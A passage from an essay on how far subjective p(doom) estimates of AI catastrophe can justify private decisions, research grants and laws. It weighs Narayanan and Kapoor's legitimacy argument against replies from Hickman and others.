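Ngo advises speakers to describe their models, as in "I see vanishingly few plausible paths by which we survive", in words that stay accurate whether or not they have allowed for the unknown. He would prefer to avoid numbers here, but he advises anyone who gives one to say how allowing for the unknown would change it. He objects to numbers partly because people differ in how they count what they don't know. Someone might think catastrophe 50% likely and survival 10% likely, and have no idea about the remaining 40%. She will report a 50% chance of catastrophe if she thinks people who predict catastrophe bear the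 burden of proof, and 90% if she thinks people who predict survival do.

Admitting ignorance doesn't always lower a p(doom) by much. One reader of *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* pointed out that people who doubt their model have to fall back on what they would believe without it. If a forecaster is 80% sure of a model that gives 90%, and would otherwise say 50%, her estimate should be 82%. If she would otherwise say 1%, it should still be about 72%. Another reader argued that people who say the future is unknowable should explain why, step by step, or they too are asking others to trust their intuition.

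Following Ngo's advice, the researcher could tell her colleague that she has watched many proposals fail and doesn't know of one she expects to work. He could then ask about particular proposals instead of dwelling on the 80%. This would improve the conversation, but he still couldn't check her unspoken sense.

### The argument from legitimacy

A private listener only has to decide what to believe and do. A government has to answer to the people it restricts, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue in AI as Normal Technology that p(doom) can't help it do so:

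1. A state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.
2. If a government restricts AI because of a probability, it must therefore be able to explain that probability to the public, using an explanation from the forecaster.
3. A forecaster can try to persuade a sceptic by induction from past cases, by deduction from a theory, or by asking for trust in her judgment.
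4. Induction fails because AI catastrophe has no suitable reference class.
5. Deduction fails because no reliable theory covers technological progress and how people will govern it.
6. Trust in her judgment fails because skill at other forecasts may not carry over, and a track record may not reveal that someone exaggerates very rare risks (as with forecasters F and G).
7. Governments should therefore not restrict AI on the basis of such probabilities.

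A Sherlock Holmes story illustrates deduction. Holmes can put the chance of catching a burglar at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a jewel. Some AI forecasters similarly try to deduce how much computing power human-level AI needs by assuming it is about as much as a brain uses. Even if that assumption is right, they can't deduce from it whether people would lose control of such AI.

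The legitimacy argument is strong against using an exact, unexplained number as the reason for a law. But a government might explain a restriction without any number, by citing the researcher's three stated reasons, such as the race between developers. People can dispute those reasons, and a legislature can hear evidence on them. The argument therefore applies much more to the unexplained sense that raises her estimate from 40% to 80% than to the reasons behind the 40%. If that sense is accurate, a government that ignores it will underestimate the danger, and under Narayanan and Kapoor's principle it must accept that underestimate.

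The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy* (2024) accuses the two of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning. But they largely accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events. They argue that nobody has justified the probabilities of AI catastrophe well enough for public policy.

### Hickman's reply

Molly Hickman works for Metaculus but gave her own views in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She argues that everyone makes claims about the future, and that numbers are clearer than phrases such as "negligible risk". She cites a test in which 23 NATO officers differed widely on what such phrases meant.

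People can also track how an estimate changes as news arrives. In December 2021, Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The forecasters' combined probability was 34% on 15 December, when *Foreign Policy* judged that Russia probably wouldn't invade. It was 45% on 28 January and jumped to 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying that Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is good evidence for the value of forecasting wars, but Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasters have shown skill in geopolitics.

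Hickman also imagines two people, one who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. An AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the US power grid for a day. The first person had given this a 1% chance and raises their estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand, while the second had given it an 80% chance and raises theirs only to 10.2%. The first person's numbers are inconsistent, because an event with a 1% chance can raise another probability at most a hundredfold, here to one in 10,000. Hickman missed this mistake, but it supports her general point, since nobody could have found it if both people had just said "unlikely".

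Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that people misread numbers too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, which bewildered experts. Hickman thinks the exact spread of p(doom) forecasts matters less to policymakers than the warning signs forecasters identify and the level of risk a government is willing to accept. She therefore defends numbers mainly as a way to think and communicate, and people can accept that defense without accepting an unexplained 80% as grounds for a law.

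### Inaction and its assumptions

A more direct reply is that governments also need a view of the risk when they decide to leave AI alone. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* suggests that machine-learning researchers mostly do little about the danger because of an implicit sense that things go well by default. That sense is as hard to examine as the researcher's unexplained estimate.

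Suppose a restriction would take away 1% of everything people value and halve the chance of losing all of it. The restriction is worth adopting if the chance without it is above 2%. A government that weighs the losses against the gains and rejects it is therefore acting as if the chance were no higher than 2%, whether or not any official has said so.

But Narayanan and Kapoor don't think governments should decide this way. If a state needs an adequate explanation to restrict people, it can decline to restrict them without estimating the risk. They defend this asymmetry by saying that people who want restrictions bear the burden of proof. Yet permitting dangerous AI also exposes people to something they could reasonably reject. Political philosophers disagree about whether a state must justify what it allows as fully as what it forbids, and forecasts can't resolve that disagreement.

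*AI as Normal Technology* also claims that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One reader asked how the paper could predict this after arguing that the uncertainty is so great. The paper gives reasons, including that limiting powerful AI to a few companies leaves fewer people able to do safety research. But this is still a prediction about an unprecedented situation, and the reader was right to ask for the same standard on both sides.

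Another reader observed that policymakers need to know how much a policy would change the risk. If astronomers were sure that people could deflect an asteroid, the chance of extinction would be close to zero, but cancelling the deflection for that reason would be foolish. A p(doom) likewise includes a guess about what governments will do. Two people who agree on 10% may disagree about whether a law would lower it.

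### Jobs, grants and laws

How much explanation a decision needs depends on who bears its costs. The positions imply roughly the following:

| Decision | Narayanan and Kapoor | Hickman | Those who say inaction needs defending too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private choice, such as changing jobs | None, and a forecast may help | None, but a number makes disagreements clearer | None |
| Public money for research | Reasons to think the work will be useful under different views of AI | A forecast and the main uncertainties behind it | Reasons for refusing the money as well as for spending it |
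| Coercive law | An explanation that reasonable people can't reject | The warning signs and the level of risk that would justify action | A stated view of the risk from supporters and opponents |

Someone who trusts the researcher could reasonably take a job in AI safety because of her 80% estimate. A research funder could also give her testimony some weight, since a grant restricts nobody and may produce evidence that other people can check. But it would be unfair to close a company because of a feeling its owners can't examine or answer.

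Laws also vary in how much explanation they need. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan name three features that raise the standard for justifying a measure: it responds to harm that hasn't happened, it restricts people who aren't directly responsible, or it bypasses the normal process of government. They consider voluntary testing before release fairly mild and licences for AI models far more intrusive. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), which argued that AI is not a normal technology.

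Their examples mostly concern criminals who misuse AI, and they can fairly say that a company isn't directly responsible for those crimes. But a company is much more directly responsible if its own AI escapes its control. By their standard, a law passed in the normal way to prevent such escapes would need less justification than a ban on releasing models that criminals might misuse.

### Policies for a wide range of estimates

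Governments can avoid some of the dispute by choosing measures that make sense at almost any p(doom). In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor recommend "no regret" policies, which are meant to remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. Examples include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, reports of AI failures, and more technical expertise in government.

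Such policies would be reasonable for the listener at 3.5%, the colleague at 40% and the researcher at 80%, so a government could adopt them without deciding whose number to believe. But a government that does only what would be worthwhile when the risk is negligible will be badly unprepared if the researcher is right. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that governments can't always avoid deciding whom to believe. Open release of AI models, for instance, may spread power and strengthen defences if AI is a normal technology, but make a superintelligence harder to control.

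Governments could also prepare restrictions before deciding whether to use them. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, reproduces a statement that asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Its signatories include the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. Developing those tools would need about as much justification as other public research, while using them to slow a company down would need much more. In the meantime, governments could fund public tests of new alignment proposals. If the researcher predicted which ones would fail and was usually right, officials would have a reason to take her intuition seriously, and they could explain that reason to the public.
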